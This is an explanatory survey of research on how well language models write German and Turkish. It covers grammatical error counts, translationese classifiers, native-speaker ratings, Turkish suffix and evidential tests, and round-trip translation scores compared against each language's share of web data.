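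Both systems first described each shot in English and then condensed the result into German, so some English phrasing could be expected. The error scheme had a label for it, illustrated by *justiert ihr Haar*, a literal copy of "adjusts her hair". The German annotator never used this label, while in Italian it accounted for 8% of GPT-4o's errors and 10% of Qwen's. Rios and colleagues conclude that the models had more trouble with Italian. But each language had only one annotator, and the German one left two other labels unused, so personal habit may explain part of the difference.

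An older study gives more detail about the grammar. Hohenwalde, Wahl and Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Kann ChatGPT komplexe wissenschaftsjournalistische Texte verständlich machen?*, had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 20 popular science articles in simple German. Two people then went through the results together and found 8.65 errors per article on average:

- 7.4 errors of meaning, such as turning a claim about AI applications into one about computer programs in general
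- 0.65 errors of syntax, mostly in the handling of quotations
- 0.6 errors in the form of words, a group that includes case and gender but also tense, capitals and compounds

One case error was *aus künstlichen Erbgut* ("from artificial genetic material"), where the adjective should be *künstlichem*. One word-order error was *Aber man sollte noch nicht zu früh sich freuen* ("but one shouldn't celebrate too soon"), where *sich* belongs directly after *sollte*. The rewritten articles averaged 2,140 characters, so an error in a word's form occurred about once every 3,600 characters (roughly 500 words). Both examples are still easy to understand, but the errors of meaning can mislead anyone who doesn't have the original.

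No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count case, gender and word-order errors separately in generated German. Current models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), but without such a count this is unconfirmed. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) notes that the vast majority of studies of such text deal with English, and that the frequency of grammatical errors seems to depend largely on the language.

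Machine translations of English tests contain more obvious faults. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that older German versions of common benchmarks often have unidiomatic phrasing and grammatical errors. Word order causes a further problem in tests that ask a model to complete a sentence. "She has read the book" ends with the noun, but *Sie hat das Buch gelesen* ends with the verb, so the model has to predict a different kind of word in German. A low German score on such a test may be due to the translation rather than the model. When the researchers translated the tests again, they had to discard fewer than 0.5% of the items.

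The good results for grammar also apply only to standard German. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) examines 100 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote in Bavarian, a group of dialects with far less written text than standard German. The model did not use Bavarian grammar, vocabulary or spelling consistently. In *am Meer is's auch nett* ("it's nice by the sea too"), it correctly contracted *ist es* to *is's* but kept the standard spelling of *auch*. In other sentences it left out letters that a Bavarian speaker would keep. Its word choice leaned towards Bavarian traditions, and the researchers suspect this reflects the kind of Bavarian text in its training data.

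### A classifier for translated German

Lists of errors mostly don't capture naturalness, so Valentini and colleagues used a statistical classifier to look for translationese. They cut speeches from the European Parliament into passages of about 2,000 tokens. The German training set had 3,200 passages by native speakers and 3,200 that human translators had translated from English.

The classifier used only surface features of each passage. The main ones were the frequencies of function words, such as articles and conjunctions, and of sequences of up to three parts of speech. Others included average sentence length, average word length and punctuation. The researchers left out features based on meaning because a classifier might otherwise distinguish native German speakers from British ones by the topics they discuss.

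They used a support vector machine, which here amounts to a weighted sum:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Each $x_i$ is the normalized value of a feature, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $b$ is a constant. The classifier labels a passage as translated if its score is positive. The German classifier was 99.79% accurate on human text. Its training set contained no machine-written text, so it could not have learned patterns specific to Google Translate or a particular language model.

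To get comparable text from models, the researchers gave them the opening sentence of a parliamentary statement and asked them to continue it in the same style. Native speakers wrote the German instructions in their own words, since a translated prompt might push a model towards translationese. The paper does not specify whether the German opening sentences were originally written in German or translated, and translated ones could have the same effect.

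| German text | Passages classified as translated |
|---|---|
| Written directly by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2% |
| Written directly by Llama 3.3 70B | 37.6% |
| English speeches translated by Gemini | 100% |
| English speeches translated by Llama | 100% |

By this measure, both models' own German is much closer to native text than their translations are. It is still far from the human speeches, hardly any of which the classifier mislabelled. The percentages count whole passages, so Gemini's 60.2% is not the share of its sentences that sound translated. A passage that barely meets the classifier's threshold for translated text counts the same as one full of English turns of phrase.

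#### Translation or machine style?

The classifier might have been reacting to the general style of language models rather than to signs of translation. Valentini and colleagues included several controls to test this. They ran English speeches by people and English text by the two models through Google Translate. If the classifier detects translation, both should score high, but if it responds to machine style, the model text should score higher than the speeches. The last two rows of the table are a similar control, because they are also translations of text that people wrote.

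For the English baseline, Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier on native English speeches and on translations from ten languages. It classified some of the models' English as translated, but a considerably smaller share than the German classifier did for their German. Part of the German score may therefore reflect machine style in general, and the rest may be specific to German. The two classifiers are not quite equivalent, because the German one could learn traces of English in particular, while the English one had to learn features shared by translations from ten languages.

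The researchers then repeated the experiment on Europarl-UdS, a cleaner version of the speeches limited to confirmed native speakers. This time, the English classifier found little or no translationese in the models' English, but their German scored as translated "18-26% more than in English". The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points, but they almost certainly are, because a 26% increase on a score near zero would be negligible.

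On that reading, the classifier flagged perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the German passages, compared with 60.2% for Gemini on the original corpus. But it was also less sensitive than the original classifier, catching 76% of Gemini's translations and 61% of Llama's where the original caught all of them, and it had a training set less than half the size. The gap between German and English appears in both corpora, but its size depends heavily on which speeches the classifier was trained on.

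#### *Auch* and *äußerst*

The feature with the largest weight was *auch* ("also"), at −0.327, so frequent use of it is a strong sign of native German. *Äußerst* ("extremely"), with a weight of +0.200, is a sign of translation. If the normalized frequency of *auch* rises by 0.5, the score falls by about 0.16, and the frequency of *äußerst* would have to rise by 0.8 to cancel that.

German speakers use *auch* in many places where English has no matching word. For example, *Warum auch nicht?* means "Why not?" Nothing in the English text prompts a translator to add *auch*, which may be why translations contain less of it than German originals.

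Gemini and Llama largely avoided *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that in translations. Valentini and colleagues found more generally that the models rarely used words that are conspicuous in translated German, and differed from native writers mainly in how often they used ordinary words. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences removes the conspicuous words because raters notice them. A missing *auch* is hard to object to, because the sentence is usually fine without it.

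#### What a native reader noticed

Valentini and colleagues also gave a native speaker 60 German sentences, drawn from the human, machine-written and translated texts, and asked which were translations. The annotator flagged none of Gemini's directly written sentences and 37.5% of Llama's, including 12.5% that the annotator thought might be either translated or generated. The usual reason was an odd word or combination of words.

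This seems to contradict the classifier, which flagged Gemini more often than Llama, but the annotator probably saw only about eight sentences from each model. Llama's percentages correspond to three out of eight and one out of eight. If 30% of Gemini's sentences sounded translated, a random sample of eight would contain no such sentences about 6% of the time. The annotator was also one of the paper's authors, although the sentences were unlabeled.

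The tasks also differed, because the classifier could count *auch* across 2,000 tokens while the annotator saw only a single sentence. So both results can be right, and Gemini's German may read well sentence by sentence but differ from native usage over several pages. It is still unknown whether readers would notice the difference at that length, because nobody in the study read whole passages.

### Less translationese in Greek and Pashto

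Valentini and colleagues found that both models produced less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German or Spanish. A lack of training data alone therefore does not seem to explain translationese, because German should then have less of it than Greek, and Greek less than Pashto.

The Greek result is fairly reliable, because the classifier was 99.95% accurate on human text and recognized all of Gemini's translations. The Pashto result is less certain, because its classifier was only 87.5% accurate and missed 17% of Gemini's translations. The native Pashto text came from 500 Wikipedia articles, some of which may be translations from English. A classifier that learns to treat such articles as native will mistake some translationese for native text.

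Valentini and colleagues suggest that models may have seen less translated text in Greek and Pashto, or that these languages' flexible word order makes English patterns easier to avoid. They also point out that German and Spanish resemble English more closely, which could make interference more likely. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A low score also doesn't guarantee good writing. In Spanish, the classifier flagged 34.7% of Llama's passages as translations, compared with 56.6% of Gemini's. Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as people or Gemini did. Frequent use of *el* raises the score, so Llama's infrequent use lowered its score and also made its Spanish less like either people's or Gemini's. A model could likewise get a low score for clumsy or faulty Pashto that doesn't read much like a translation from English.

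### How German readers rate machine-written text

Manakhimova, Macketanz and Möller (2025), researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and TU Berlin, asked German speakers to describe their impressions in *Quality of Experience of German Machine Translation and Automatic Text Summarization*. They derived the dimensions of quality from the speakers' ratings instead of choosing them in advance.

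The researchers began with about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives for each kind of text, such as "precise" and "vague", and cut these to about 20 after a pilot. Participants rated each text on a seven-point scale between the two adjectives. They knew that the texts might contain errors, but not that machines had written them. The survey on 45 translations was completed by 350 people, and the survey on 40 summaries by 425. The researchers discarded careless responses, such as those that gave every pair the same value, which left 10 to 20 ratings per text.

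A factor analysis then looked for scales that rise and fall together. If people who find a text precise almost always find it complete as well, the two scales probably measure the same thing. Four dimensions remained for each kind of text:

| Translations | Share of variance | Summaries | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 53.2% | Linguistic logic | 54.4% |
| Grammaticality | 10.5% | Complexity | 14.3% |
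| Complexity | 8.4% | Clarity | 10.6% |
| Transparency | 8.0% | Predictability | 2.6% |

A second study cut the questionnaire from twenty questions to four, with one adjective pair per dimension. The new ratings correlated with the earlier ones at about 0.8, so the shorter version can replace the longer one without losing much.

Precision, completeness and logic account for far more of the variation between texts than grammar does. The researchers removed pairs of terms that fitted none of the dimensions well or overlapped with several. For summaries, they dropped "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". For translations, they dropped "fluent" and "non-fluent", as well as *muttersprachlich* and *fremdsprachlich* ("native" and "foreign-language"). The final scheme therefore has no separate score for naturalness and cannot be used to confirm or contradict the findings on *auch*.

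The choice of texts may partly explain this, since readers are unlikely to mind a missing *auch* among more serious errors. The translations came from a 2019 competition, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with a wide range of errors. One begins *Angesichts der Erde, die schütteln, dass Indonesien ständig übersteht*, a garbled attempt at a phrase about the earthquakes that Indonesia constantly endures.

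#### TextQ-German and its LLM-written texts

*Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026) published the ratings as a dataset called TextQ-German and added newer texts, including 77 translations and 77 summaries by language models, rated for overall quality from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). GPT-4o wrote some of these, but others came from very small models, one with only 360 million parameters. Some of the models mixed English into their German translations unless the researchers kept the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, at 0.2.

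The paper gives no average score for these texts, and an average would be misleading because of how the texts were chosen. Linguists sorted the outputs by quality and type of error, and the researchers then picked texts from across the range so that fluent ones would not dominate. A low average would result from including many bad texts, not from models usually writing badly. The dataset is meant for training programs to predict human ratings, which requires examples of poor German.

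On new texts, the best programs' predictions of overall quality were typically off by about 1.0 point for summaries and 1.2 for translations. For the four dimensions of the older summaries, a linear formula with 20 simple surface features, such as measures of sentence length and vocabulary, was almost as accurate as the best fine-tuned language model, with an error of 0.89 compared with 0.84.

Once the newer texts were included, the programs predicted translations' scores on individual dimensions worse than if they had guessed the average every time. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of old and new systems. The examples they print suggest that the older translation ratings may also run in the opposite direction from the newer ones, and combining them would then produce this kind of failure. The garbled sentence about Indonesia has a grammaticality score of 4.2, while a sentence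 in which Elizabeth Warren will take a *"harten Blick"* ("hard look") at running for president has 2.5. The Warren sentence copies an English idiom but is otherwise sound German, so it should have the higher score. Anyone who uses the translation ratings should check whether a high score means good or bad.

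## Where does generated Turkish go wrong?

In blind ratings, native speakers gave the leading models of 2024 close to full marks for fluency in Turkish. Small open models scored much lower and often chose the wrong suffix. Stronger models also make mistakes in tests that require them to build long words, but these tests don't measure how often similar mistakes appear in ordinary text.

No published study seems to compare the same models' writing in English, German and Turkish under the same conditions. *SEAHORSE* and the study by Whitehouse and colleagues include ratings in all three languages, but the raters differed between languages, as did the news articles in *SEAHORSE*. In *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Kwiecień (2026) had professional linguists rate newer models blind under a single protocol, but their eight languages include neither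 German nor Turkish. A comparison therefore has to combine separate studies, most of which cover only Turkish.

### Building a word from its suffixes

*Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can build words in Turkish and in Finnish, an unrelated language that is also agglutinative. The model received a root and a shuffled list of suffixes and had to join them in the right order. For example, the correct answer for *ev*, *-den*, *-ler* and *-imiz* would be *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"), not \**evdenlerimiz*. The suffixes already had the vowels they take in the finished word, so the model didn't have to work out vowel harmony.

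The 1,049 Turkish words came from creative writing by students at Bilkent University in Ankara. About 150 words had one suffix, another 150 had two, and so on up to seven. Each word also had a second version with an invented root, which no model can have memorized. For example, if *möf* is defined as "house" in the prompt, the answer becomes *möflerimizden*.

GPT-4 did best, but its accuracy was 43 percentage points below native speakers' on real roots and 51 points below on invented ones. In Finnish, the gaps were 41 and 49 points. The other models (Gemini 1.5, Aya 23 and Qwen 2.5) hardly did better than a program that joined the suffixes in random order. The human scores come from only two native speakers per language, but the two agreed closely, and the gaps are too large for a third speaker to have changed the result much.

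GPT-4's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the number of suffixes rose. People did about as well on long words as on short ones, and their few mistakes were typos or overlooked letters. Because a single mistake makes the whole word wrong, a model's accuracy can fall steeply even if it is no more likely to get each suffix wrong in a long word than in a short one. If a model had a 30% chance of getting each suffix wrong, independently of the others, it would get 70% of words right with one suffix, 34% with three and 8% with seven.

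Suffix order was only part of the problem. When the prompt listed the suffixes in the correct order, so that the model only had to join them, accuracy improved by up to 20%, which was not enough to close GPT-4's gap.

#### Valid words, but not the requested ones

Ismayilzada and colleagues also checked 363 of GPT-4's wrong answers by hand. An answer could have more than one fault:

| Fault in GPT-4's wrong answers | Real roots | Invented roots |
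|---|---|---|
| Not a valid Turkish word | 31% | 79% |
| Broke the instructions | 91% | 75% |
| Contained suffixes that were not on the list | 67% | 52% |

With real roots, most of the wrong answers were valid Turkish words that didn't match the request. Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards common words. For example, a model that should write *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") might write *evlerinden* ("from their houses"). In a translation, this would change the meaning but still be grammatical.

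The test overstates how often GPT-4 would write a malformed word in ordinary text. A model that writes freely can use forms it handles well, and words with six or seven suffixes are rare in ordinary text, while the test deliberately includes as many of them as short words. GPT-4 also did somewhat better when the word had to fill a gap in a sentence, which is closer to normal writing. But the results with invented roots suggest that it relied partly on familiar words, so the risk of errors is probably highest with new terms, foreign names and unusual combinations of suffixes.

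### Grammar within a sentence

*TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) is the first set of minimal pairs for Turkish, with 1,000 pairs for each of 16 grammatical phenomena. According to *TatBLiMP* (2026), a similar benchmark for the related language Tatar, native speakers validated the Turkish pairs. Without such checks, sentences generated from templates can be unnatural, and a model might reject the correct sentence in a pair for that reason.

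The benchmark focuses particularly on two features of Turkish. One is flexible word order. *Ali elmayı yedi* and *Elmayı Ali yedi* both mean "Ali ate the apple", because the ending *-yı* marks the apple as the thing eaten wherever the word appears. The second version emphasizes Ali. In English, a model can usually identify the subject from its position, but in Turkish it has to track the endings.

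The other feature is subordination. English and German introduce many subordinate clauses with a separate word, *that* or *dass*. Turkish usually turns the verb into a kind of noun instead. *Onun geldiğini biliyorum* ("I know that she came") is literally closer to "I know her coming", and the suffixes on "coming" have to agree with "her". A minimal pair could test this with a change of one letter:

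- *Onun geldiğini biliyorum.* ("I know that she came.")
- \**Onun geldiğimi biliyorum.* (roughly "I know her my coming")

In *TurBLiMP*, Başar and colleagues also asked people how acceptable the sentences were. Even the leading models they tested had trouble with some of the phenomena. This is evidence that the weakness extends beyond the small models that dominate most Turkish benchmarks, although the leading models tested are now more than a year old.

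#### Correcting mistakes

Older open models did poorly at correcting faulty Turkish. *CETVEL* (Er, Kesen and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 open models, none with more than 70 billion parameters, on 23 Turkish tasks. The error-correction task used about 22,000 sentence pairs in which a program had inserted mistakes following 25 rules written by experts. Missed mistakes and wrong corrections both lower the score, which runs from 0 to 100. The scores for summaries and translations measure how much of the wording matches a human version.

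| Model | Error correction | Summaries | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cere-Llama-3-8B | 46.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 |

Cere-Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama 3 that a Turkish company trained further on Turkish instructions, had the best score for error correction, 46.0, but could barely translate. Er and colleagues suspect that it lost much of its English during that training. Aya Expanse had the highest scores in the table for summaries and translation but scored close to zero for error correction. A low score for error correction therefore doesn't show that a model writes ungrammatical Turkish, since the model may have rewritten sentences too freely or misunderstood the task.

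The inserted mistakes are also unlikely to resemble a model's own, because they follow rules about how people misspell or misuse Turkish. A model may instead add a valid but unwanted suffix, as GPT-4 did. Some of the other tasks draw on public datasets of the kind that Umutlu, Cengiz and colleagues found to be full of faults. Er and colleagues acknowledge that the material may be noisy but argue that the information needed to solve the tasks is still accurate.

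Training a model specifically for Turkish did not guarantee better results. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the Turkish companies Trendyol and Commencis had lower average scores than Mistral 7B, the general model they were built from. Two others, Turna and Kanarya, were trained from scratch only on Turkish and ranked near the bottom, though they were also very small.

### Endings that mark how the speaker knows

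Turkish speakers use *-di* for past events they vouch for and *-miş* for hearsay or inference. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether the choice also depends on how far the speaker trusts a source. Two of their sentences, each missing its final word, begin "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water" and "According to the lady next door, the water". The information is secondhand in both, so a difference in the choice of suffix can't be due to one being firsthand and the other hearsay.

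The 75 native speakers, all living in Turkey, each completed 20 sentences with trustworthy sources and 20 with less trustworthy ones, along with 20 unrelated sentences. About three in ten answers to the relevant sentences had neither ending. Ten language models then completed a larger set of 200 sentences under three prompts. The first asked for the missing word, the second also required the past tense, and the third offered one word with each ending. The table gives the share of *-di* among answers that had one of the two endings:

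| | More trusted source | Less trusted source | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 67.7% | 51.8% | 15.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, any word | 98.5% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, past tense | 97.9% | 84.5% | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, choice of two | 78.9% | 66.3% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, any word | 94.7% | 89.0% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, past tense | 88.9% | 92.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, choice of two | 81.0% | 77.0% | 4.0 |

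Gemma 3's answers shifted in the same direction as people's under every prompt. But when it had to supply the word itself, it used *-di* far more than people did. After a less trusted source, native speakers chose *-miş* almost half the time, while Gemma 3 chose it 11% to 16% of the time. Over a long text, a model that does this would sound more certain than a Turkish writer. This matters less in these sentences, because the opening words already give the claim's source.

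Most of the other models did worse or gave too few usable answers to judge. Trendyol's 7B model produced neither ending under the first two prompts but chose *-miş* every time under the third. The *-di* word was option A and the *-miş* word option B, so a bias toward one letter would look like a bias toward one ending.

Karakaş and Şimşek also calculated the models' accuracy in the third task, counting *-di* as correct after a trusted source and *-miş* as correct after a less trusted one. Nine of the ten models scored between 50% and 58%, which the researchers call close to chance. The tenth almost never gave a valid answer. But by the same rule, the native speakers' choices between the two endings would score only about 58% (the average of 67.7% and 48.2%), so a model score in the fifties is weak evidence of a gap between models and people. The comparison is rough, because people had to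 think of the word themselves while the models chose from two.

The models' inconsistency is better evidence that they have not learned the native pattern, since a model that had learned it should show it more steadily. In a Turkish version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the difference between the two kinds of source was 6.9 points under the first prompt, 2.2 under the second and 16.0 under the third. None of the differences in the third task remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models.

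The study tested only small and medium-sized open models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, one has only 10 million, and another was built for astrology in Turkish. The study included no leading commercial models, and *TurBLiMP* doesn't cover these endings, so it is unknown whether the best models use *-di* too often.

### Ratings of whole texts

The most direct evidence on ordinary writing comes from native speakers who read the output. *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models in Turkish, Japanese and Cantonese. In each language, the models answered 100 factual questions, summarized 50 documents, translated 100 sentences from English and continued 15 conversations that involved local customs or idioms. Three native speakers per language, all with a background in linguistics or translation,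 rated the outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

The Turkish averages, which leave out the conversations, were:

| Model | Fluency and grammar | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 3.0 |

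The best and worst models differ by 1.6 points in fluency, so "AI-written Turkish" can range from nearly faultless to visibly poor. Model size and age both matter, since the two weakest models are also from 2023.

These averages probably overstate how well the models write longer texts. Questions made up 100 of the 250 items, and the answer to a factual question can be a single name, which leaves little room for bad grammar. If every short answer received a 5 and each item counted equally, Llama 3.1's summaries and translations would average about 3.8 instead of 4.3. GPT-4o's would average about 4.7, which is still very high.

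#### What the raters noticed

Xia and colleagues mainly list problems of style for GPT-4o and GPT-4, such as text that is too formal or too long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was occasionally blunt in sensitive Turkish conversations. They report missing case suffixes for Llama 3.1 70B, and the smallest models often got case endings or plural suffixes wrong. Among these models, the weaker ones had trouble with grammar, while the stronger ones' remaining faults were mostly in tone. The scores can't confirm this pattern because the rating scale combined fluency with grammar.

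Xia and colleagues call Llama 3.1's missing suffixes "minor", and many are, but not all. *Kitabı okudum* means "I read the book", and *kitap okudum*, without the case ending, means "I read a book" or "I did some reading". Both are correct Turkish, so a reader can't tell that anything is missing. Other omissions make a sentence hard to interpret. *Ayşe'yi Ali gördü* means "Ali saw Ayşe", but in \**Ayşe Ali gördü* nothing marks who saw whom. Using *der* for *den* in German creates a similar problem, but German word order helps the reader more in guessing what the writer meant.

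Fluent text could also contain factual errors. When asked who Turkey's first female pilot was, Llama 2 13B named Vecihi Hürkuş, a male aviator, instead of Sabiha Gökçen. The larger models answered correctly.

Every model scored higher for fluency in Turkish than in Japanese, and higher in Japanese than in Cantonese. Xia and colleagues advise against comparing the languages directly, because they couldn't make the tasks equally difficult. The gap between Turkish and Japanese is only 0.1 for most models and could easily be the result of slightly stricter Japanese raters. For Mistral 7B, the gap between Turkish (3.2) and Cantonese (2.3) is much larger, and it fits the raters' reports that weaker models mixed Mandarin into their Cantonese. The raters judged only model output, so it is unclear how close a fluency score of 4.8 is to the Turkish of a competent writer.

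### English, German and Turkish in the same test

Two tests include all three languages, but neither measures text quality. In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), Weissweiler and colleagues had ChatGPT inflect invented words in English, German, Turkish and Tamil. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT was most accurate in German. Ismayilzada and colleagues point out that the invented-word test covered only a handful of forms in each language, so it gave little evidence about long Turkish words.

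Moskvina and colleagues tested reading comprehension in 12 languages. In a typical item, John deceives Mary, Lucy "was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaking linguists adapted the 40 English items to the other languages. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took the test in 40 separate runs, and 40 native speakers per language each took it once. Both the models and the people answered every question three times each time they took the test.

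| Estimated accuracy | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 91% | 82% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 88% | 88% |

The paper compares languages by odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one language by those in another:

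$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1 / (1 - p_1)}{p_2 / (1 - p_2)}$$

For GPT-4o, the odds are 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6, in English and 0.78 / 0.22, or about 3.5, in Turkish. The ratio of English to Turkish odds is 1.31, calculated from unrounded figures, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Its p-value is 0.067, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The ratio of English to German odds is 0.68, with a p-value below 0.001, so GPT-4o was reliably more accurate in German than in English.

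GPT-4o's Turkish was clearly worse than its English only in consistency. Moskvina and colleagues counted a set of three answers as stable if all three were right or all three were wrong. The odds of a stable set were significantly higher in English than in Turkish, by a factor of 2.34. English and German did not differ significantly. If 80% of the English sets were stable (odds of 4), for example, an odds ratio of 2.34 would mean that 63% of the Turkish sets were stable (odds of 1.71).

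The other two models didn't show the same pattern. Grok-3 was significantly less accurate in both German and Turkish than in English, while DeepSeek-V3 was significantly more accurate in both. None of the three models was most accurate in English, and they generally did well in Spanish and Italian. If Turkish grammar were the main obstacle, all three should have been less accurate in Turkish than in English.

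The test also measures understanding rather than writing. A model answers with one word, usually the Turkish for "yes" or "no", so it never has to build a chain of suffixes or keep endings consistent across a paragraph. Its grasp of passive sentences, for example, could be better or worse than its written Turkish. The items are all short sentences of the same general type, so even as a test of understanding they cover only a small part of each language.

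### Newer models

No study seems to have rated the Turkish writing of the leading models of 2026, and the ratings by Xia and colleagues stop at models from 2024. Other languages show signs of rapid progress. Burkert and colleagues tested models from 2025 on tasks such as writing paragraphs and conversations, and three linguists rated each text. In Kinyarwanda, which has little text on the web, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 4.5 on several tasks, whereas the previous generation of models could barely write coherently. Turkish has far more training text than Kinyarwanda, so the best current models probably no longer make frequent mistakes with common suffixes.

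The study also compared models with professional linguists who wrote similar texts. The linguists averaged about 4.5 and did not rank first in any language, but they had little time and no editor, so their texts don't represent the best that people can write. RWS, the company behind the study, sells language and AI data services and has a commercial interest in the subject, although a result that favours models over linguists doesn't obviously promote those services.

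A newer model doesn't always write better. GPT-5 fell behind smaller models on several writing tasks where GPT-4o had been competitive, and its results were particularly weak in Chinese and Polish. GPT-4o's successors may therefore score below its 4.8 for Turkish, so a developer who plans to generate Turkish training data would need to have native speakers check the particular model they use.

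## Does quality follow the amount of training data?

Quality broadly follows the amount of training data. Models lose much more of a text's meaning when they translate into languages with few web pages. But models do far better in Maltese than its tiny share of the web would suggest, and GPT-5 wrote worse Polish than several of its competitors. Translationese doesn't follow the amount of data, since Valentini and colleagues found less of it in Greek and Pashto than in German.

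The broadest evidence comes from *M-GATE*, in which Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Its two main tests measure how well models translate and whether they notice grammatical mistakes. Only the translation scores can be compared between languages.

### Translating into a language and back

Comparing languages fairly requires equally difficult tasks and equally reliable judges, and both are hard to find. Round-trip translation avoids much of the problem. For example, a model translates an English sentence into Fijian. In a separate request, the same model receives only the Fijian and translates it back into English. The judges then compare the two English sentences, so they don't need to know Fijian.

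Burkert and colleagues used the same 100 English items for all 29 target languages. Two language models drafted the items, and experts reviewed and rewrote them. Nearly all contain something easily lost in translation, such as irony, an idiom or an exact quantity, and the researchers wrote down the meaning that each of these had to keep. In one example, a speaker denies accusing a man of lying but points out that his figures don't match the documents. If this comes back as "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match", it gets 3 points out of 5 because the hint of dishonesty is gone, while a paraphrase that keeps the hint gets 5.

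Three small models from different companies (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) each give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, so that an average of 3 becomes 0.5. Their main results use only the 50 items that were hardest for four strong models, so everyday sentences would probably score higher.

To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips without seeing the judges' scores. The linguists' average scores correlated with the judges' averages at 0.78, while the linguists' individual scores correlated with one another at about 0.71. The judges agreed with the linguists almost equally well in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. This consistency is a clear advantage over judges that read the foreign text directly, such as those Pokharel and Agrawal found nearly useless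 in low-resource languages.

The judges were 0.29 points stricter than the linguists on high-resource languages but as strict as the linguists on low-resource ones, so if anything, their scores slightly understate the gap between languages. They also favoured models from their own companies, but only by about 0.03 points.

#### What a round trip can miss

Translating a model's German back into English doesn't show whether the German is natural or a word-for-word copy of English. If a model translates "It's raining cats and dogs" as *Es regnet Katzen und Hunde*, which Germans don't say, it can easily turn the phrase back into the English idiom and get full marks. The natural German phrase, *Es regnet in Strömen*, would also get full marks if it came back as "It's pouring".

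Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that two errors can cancel each other out, and that a low score doesn't show which of the two translations went wrong. The scores are evidence of whether the translations preserved meaning, but they provide little evidence of whether the intermediate text was grammatical or natural.

### Translation scores and web pages

The table shows the average score across all the models for the languages that the paper singles out:

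| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across all 29 languages, the score correlates with the logarithm of the language's share at r = 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94). Statistically, the logarithm of the share accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the score between languages (r² = 0.74).

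The logarithm means that each tenfold increase in a language's share of the web goes with a similar gain in its score, about 0.12 on a straight line from Fijian to German. Moving from 0.0001% to 0.001% of the web would help as much as moving from 0.6% to 6%, although the second step takes thousands of times more text.

Related languages tend to have similar scores and similar amounts of data, so the 29 languages are not independent pieces of evidence. Burkert and colleagues checked whether this had inflated the correlation. They found a correlation of 0.86 within the Indo-European family and 0.84 among the other languages, so the pattern isn't just a difference between European languages and the rest.

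Maltese is the clearest exception. It has the same share as Kinyarwanda, but it is an official EU language. Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated texts and long-term public investment have raised its score. Translated documents are particularly good training for a translation test, so the advantage may be smaller when a model writes Maltese from scratch.

The benchmark leaves out Turkish. Turkish, with its 1.35% share, would score about 0.80, a little below German, if it fell on the straight line from Fijian to German. This is only a rough guess, because the same line predicts 0.47 for Maltese, which scored 0.74.

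A low score can also result from the language itself. Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so if "She dismissed his concerns" is translated into Turkish, even a perfect translator has to guess the pronouns when translating it back into English. The benchmark measures how much meaning a user would lose, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it can't separate a model's weakness from the distance between two languages.

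### Newer models lose less

The gap between high- and low-resource languages is smaller in newer models. Along the trend lines, the average for the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. This narrowed the gap by almost a third, from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group.

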